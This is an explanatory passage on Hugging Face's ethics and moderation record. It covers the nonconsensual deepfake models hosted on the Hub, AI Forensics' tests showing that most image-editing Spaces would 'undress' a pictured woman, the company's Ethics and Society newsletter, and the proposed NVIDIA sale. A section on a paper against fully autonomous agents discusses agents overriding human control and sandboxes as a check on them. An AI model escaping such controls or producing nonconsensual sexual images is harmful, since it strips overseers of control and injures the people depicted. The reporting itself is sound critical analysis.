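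Hugging Face did not always enforce its policies consistently. A co-founder removed a model that imitated the Chinese president singing, partly because impersonation without consent broke the company's terms, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed up.

A much larger problem followed in 2025, after Civitai, another site for sharing models, banned models of real people in May under pressure from payment processors. Civitai users, who had been making sexual images with these models, organized an archive on Discord and copied the models to Hugging Face. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them there, mostly of female celebrities. The archivists had given them names such as "Test model" and ran a separate website for looking up what each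 one really was.

This defeats the flag, which only works if visitors recognize what a repository is for. The reporter succeeded only because Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had saved a list of the deleted models and each file's digital fingerprint. Hugging Face could in principle have checked uploads against such a list, though even a slight change to a file gives it a new fingerprint.

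The policy banned sexual content made without explicit consent, but 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of a real person's likeness, which someone might use for satire. But Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of files whose names showed they were meant for making pornography of particular women, and one that produced sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. That file had been on the Hub for almost five months.

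Hugging Face told Transformer that its team was always working to identify such content and asked people to report it. When the reporters sent a list of addresses, the company removed some of the models but left others up, and it did not ban the main uploaders. At least in this case, moderation depended on outsiders to find the content.

Regulators had more success in changing the rules. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2025), warned Hugging Face that Australians were using models from the site to make child sexual abuse material, some of it depicting real children. The company then changed its terms to require uploaders to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people will use their content to make such material or pro-terror material (ConductAtlas, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, archived August 2026). Hugging Face must enforce this when it learns of a breach, and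 eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if a company fails to comply with Australia's codes and standards. The duty doesn't cover sexual images of adults, which remain under the older ban.

In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics tested how well that ban worked. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), researchers gave each of the nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked for the same picture "but topless". Seven complied, although the researchers made no attempt to trick the models. They also reviewed nearly 500 Spaces and found signs that 3% checked their output, while none checked the prompts or pictures users submitted.

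AI Forensics then set up its own image-editing Space, which recorded requests without producing any images and was not labeled for adult use. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Space received 1,081 submissions within a week, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualize someone, nearly always a woman, and 6.7%, or about 50, involved a minor. The test shows that an ordinary image editor on the Hub could attract this use without advertising for it. It covered only one week on one Space, and a few persistent users may have sent many of the requests, so it can't show how people use Spaces in general.

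*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that the French children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police's reporting service and the media regulator. In the United States, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Delangue on 30 July. Her letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026) cites WIRED's account of the company's response. Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers adopted and said it was working on it, but said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried to do so.

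On 5 August AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space will produce such images, and said it had found Spaces on the Hub that did. This doesn't refute the company's claim, because testing an app is a much smaller job than checking every request users send to it. But the prototype gives Hugging Face a way to find offending Spaces without waiting for someone to flag them. The company would have to repeat the test whenever an owner changed the Space or its model.

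## What happened to the agenda after 2022

The regulars kept to their promised schedule for about a year, publishing the first five issues close to each equinox and solstice. They published only two more after that.

| Issue | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2022 | Values and shared responsibility |
| 2 | December 2022 | Bias in machine learning |
| 3 | March 2023 | Ethical openness |
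| 4 | June 2023 | Bias in text-to-image models |
| 5 | September 2023 | Policy work in Washington and elsewhere |
| 6 | June 2024 | Data quality |
| 7 | January 2025 | AI agents |

With an issue every season, the newsletter would have reached 17 issues by September 2026, but the regulars published fewer than half that many. Mitchell still called it "seasonal" when she announced the agents issue on Hugging Face. There appears to be no eighth issue. The Machine Learning and Society team's list of its work on Hugging Face runs to 25 November 2025 and includes no later newsletter, but it also leaves out the first six issues, so it isn't conclusive.

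### The risks of openness

In September 2022 the regulars treated openness almost entirely as a strength. By March 2023 they were writing on Hugging Face that openness reduced control over risk, and that a company hosting other people's models could amplify harm. They rejected an "all-or-nothing" view of releases, because a developer can also publish a model with a restrictive license, a warning or a form for requesting access.

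They proposed deciding how to treat a model by looking at where it came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. Two image generators with nearly identical files could therefore get different treatment if a laboratory had documented one for research and an anonymous user had uploaded the other for harassment. This approach applied the first issue's case-by-case reasoning to what outsiders put on the Hub.

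The regulars also sorted ethical work into six categories, based on Spaces that users had contributed:

- Rigorous work examines failures, protects privacy and tells users about a project's limits.
- Consentful work supports the self-determination of people who use a technology or feel its effects.
- Socially conscious work supports social, environmental or scientific efforts.
- Sustainable work looks for ways to make machine learning less damaging to the environment.
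- Inclusive work widens the range of people who build machine learning and benefit from it.
- Inquisitive work draws attention to inequality and power.

The six categories look a lot like the list of values that the regulars had declined to give six months earlier. The regulars presented them as tags for finding projects, expected to revise them, and didn't require a Space to fit all six. They also derived the categories from users' projects, which matched the earlier claim that values develop from how people use the Hub. But they must have had some idea of what counted as ethical to choose which Spaces to sort. Their group's profile on Hugging Face even lists the categories as its interests, reworded as nouns such as "Rigor" and "Consent".

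The six are probably best read as the regulars' own values. They place no obligations on Hugging Face as a business, and they don't help a developer whose values conflict, for instance when supporting more languages takes more computing power. The content policy of June 2023 departed more clearly from the first issue, because it made consent a value for the whole company and came with rules.

### Bias, lawmakers and data

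The December 2022 issue argued that developers could tackle bias at any step, including deciding whom to involve, defining the task, choosing data and training the model. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #4* (2023), on text-to-image models, returned to this subject.

OpenAI filtered the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2 and found that this could amplify bias. One suggested reason was that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, so a filter for sexual images would remove more pictures of women. Bias can also enter when someone uses the model. Many image generators relied on the model CLIP to interpret prompts, and CLIP tended to treat white, middle-aged men as the default person.

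Hugging Face's researchers built a tool that averages the faces a model produces for a profession, such as janitor, so that visitors can compare models. Another tool groups similar faces without assigning them a gender or ethnicity, which avoids treating invented people as if they had real identities. However, the regulars had no standard test to recommend for bias in image generators, and they did not think technology alone could solve the problem.

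The regulars also asked whether developers should build models that show society as it ought to be. Values differ between cultures and change over time, so somebody would have to choose whose ideal to use, and the regulars left that question open. This is consistent with refusing to write a general list of values, but it doesn't help a developer much. An image generator asked for pictures of chief executives will show some proportion of women, and leaving that proportion to the training data is also a choice. The regulars were more definite that context matters. A graphic designer can notice a stereotype and change the prompt, while a biased police sketch could direct suspicion at the wrong people.

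By then, Hugging Face was taking its views to governments. According to the same issue, the company had responded to a US government consultation on holding AI developers accountable, stressing documentation, open collaboration and access for outsiders. The September 2023 issue was mainly about policy work.

Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee wrote Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #6* for the regulars after Google's AI search had recommended putting glue on pizza. They defined good data as data that suits its purpose. For example, a model that predicts heart disease needs patients' histories and exact doses of medication, but seldom their phone numbers. They also argued that good data benefits developers, because cleaner and smaller datasets can produce models that cost less to run.

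One of their examples bears on Mitchell's 2021 goal that people be able to contest the use of their data. For OBELICS, a dataset of images and text, Hugging Face's researchers used an outside service to remove images that had been opted out of AI training or redistribution. This gives people a way to refuse, but only if they know about the service and act in time. It does not affect models that developers have already trained on the images.

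### Advice against fully autonomous agents

*AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli, was the seventh issue of Hugging Face's newsletter. It defines an agent as a system that can break a goal into steps and carry them out without a person directing each one, and it ranks systems on five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths the developer has written, and at the third, it decides which function to run and with what inputs. At the fourth, a multi-step agent also decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the highest level, the system writes new code and runs it.

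Each level transfers some control from people to the system, and the authors argued that the risk to people rises with it. Developers want agents partly because they don't have to predict every action an agent takes, but this also means they can't rule out dangerous actions. Steps that are harmless on their own may do damage together, and one failure can lead to others. An agent that can use someone's bank account to buy things for them can also empty it. The authors examined the values that companies cite when promoting agents and found potential benefits for most of them, but none for trust or truthfulness.

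They concluded that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because a system that can write and run code beyond the developer's constraints could override all human control. They thought semi-autonomous agents might be worth the risk, depending on the task and how much control people kept.

An agent that can write and run its own code may not be able to override all human control, because a developer can run the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment without access to other files or the internet. The paper partly allows for this by exempting code options that the developer constrains. But nearly every real system has some constraints, so it is hard to tell which agents the paper would forbid. Its argument about incentives is stronger. People give an agent wider access and watch it less closely because this makes it more useful, so safeguards are likely to weaken over time.

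The four authors developed the argument in a February 2025 paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. Mitchell discussed it the following month in All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*. The industry has moved toward greater autonomy, and programmers now routinely use agents that write and run their own code. Hugging Face was also helping people build agents with its software library, smolagents, and the authors adapted their five levels from a post about it. They closed by recommending better tests, clear disclosure and open-source development, but did not propose keeping fully autonomous agents off the Hub.

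In March 2025, according to the list on Hugging Face, the company's Machine Learning and Society team objected to a draft European code of practice for general-purpose AI. The draft treated "loss of control" as a systemic risk. The team called this scientifically unsubstantiated and said it would disproportionately burden small and open developers. This is hard to reconcile with the warning that others at the company had given two months earlier about agents that could override all human control. The agents paper concerns a design that developers can choose not to build, while the code would have put duties on developers of general-purpose models. However, both positions depend on how likely people are to lose control of such systems.

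### The research team's record

The newsletter gradually stopped appearing while the team was becoming more productive. The team's list of work has about 80 entries, more than 50 of them from 2025. Many are blog posts under individual researchers' names, which may have replaced the newsletter as the easiest way to publish. The count slightly overstates the team's output, because one paper on bias in image generators appears twice and a single project can have separate entries for a paper, a dataset and a blog post.

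In its October 2025 account on Hugging Face, the team listed four priorities. It chose research questions based on what people were doing on the Hub, and combined technical knowledge with other disciplines instead of reinventing them. It tried to publish work in a form that outsiders could question and adapt. It treated ethics, regulation, sustainability and design as related but separate perspectives on a problem. The first priority is the most distinctive, because few other research groups work inside a site with millions of models. It could also lead the team to neglect closed systems, which have many users but leave little trace on the Hub.

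On the same day, the team published a demonstration of a "voice consent gate" for voice-cloning software, which can imitate a person from a recording. The gate prevents the model from starting until the speaker says a consent phrase and the software recognizes it. Someone who has only old recordings of a politician should fail, because the recordings are unlikely to contain the phrase. The gate is weaker against a determined forger, who could produce the phrase with another cloning program or run a model without a gate. It still shows what the regulars meant by operationalizing ethics, since it makes consent a condition for running the program.

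In August 2025 the team also released INTIMA, a test of how language models respond to users who express emotional attachment. The researchers found that both commercial and open models favored emotional engagement over psychological safety. The subject was connected to the company's origins, since nine years earlier Delangue had promoted its chatbot for teenagers partly by citing their attachment to it.

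In November 2025 the list added a paper on 851,000 models from the Hub and their 2.2 billion downloads. The researchers found that US companies had become less dominant, while Chinese companies and smaller developers had gained influence. They also found a decline in transparency, one of the company's three founding values. They released their full dataset so that others could check their work.

### Where the people went

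Mitchell's Berkman Klein Center profile, online in March 2026, still lists her as a researcher and chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face. Luccioni published with the team until at least November 2025, then co-founded the Sustainable AI Group and became its chief scientific officer. Maui News' *RISE Maui speaker examines costs of AI* (2026) reports that in an August talk she described a growing conflict between her work in AI and her worries about its environmental impact.

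The others' positions in 2026 are less clear. Jernite wrote a guide to the EU's AI Act for open-source developers in August 2025, and Pistilli was writing about robots for the company that November. Siili's *Turing Test Ep. 1*, a podcast from about 2024, introduces Solaiman as head of global policy, the job she had held since 2022.

### The sale to NVIDIA

NVIDIA announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. The figure is presumably a joke, since 129303 is the hugging-face emoji's number in the Unicode character standard. Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, wrote that Delangue had come to him about Hugging Face's future. The Hub then had more than 3 million models, about thirty times as many as in May 2022.

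Huang promised to keep the Hub open to every developer's models and to rival chips, and to let people keep choosing their own programming frameworks and cloud providers. The promise about chips matters because NVIDIA could profit from making its rivals' products harder to use. NVIDIA also describes itself as the largest contributor of open models and data to the Hub, so it would own the site where its models compete with everyone else's for attention.

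He wrote that NVIDIA could help improve safety, model evaluation, reliability and deployment. He did not mention the regulars, the Machine Learning and Society team or the company's work on consent and documentation. A short announcement might leave these out, so the omission is little evidence of NVIDIA's plans, but the promises of openness don't protect the ethics work. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that up to $1 billion of the price is for shares to encourage employees to stay. This could help keep the researchers, if NVIDIA still wants their work.

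The companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, if regulators allow it. The US Justice Department is asking whether NVIDIA would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use the Hub to hurt competitors, according to a Reuters report described in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Regulators could make some of Huang's promises legally binding by making them conditions of approval.

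On 12 November NVIDIA announced that Huang had resigned and that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, would take over temporarily. Huang had been a prominent supporter of open models, so his departure put NVIDIA's strategy in doubt. Delangue responded by reaffirming his commitment to open-source AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026).

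NVIDIA announced Huang's reinstatement on 23 November, only days after the chair had said that the board "does not intend" to bring him back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). By 4 December Delangue was saying that the changes had not derailed the sale. But for eleven days Huang had no power to keep the promises he had made, and a later chief executive could abandon them unless the sale contract or a regulator makes them binding.
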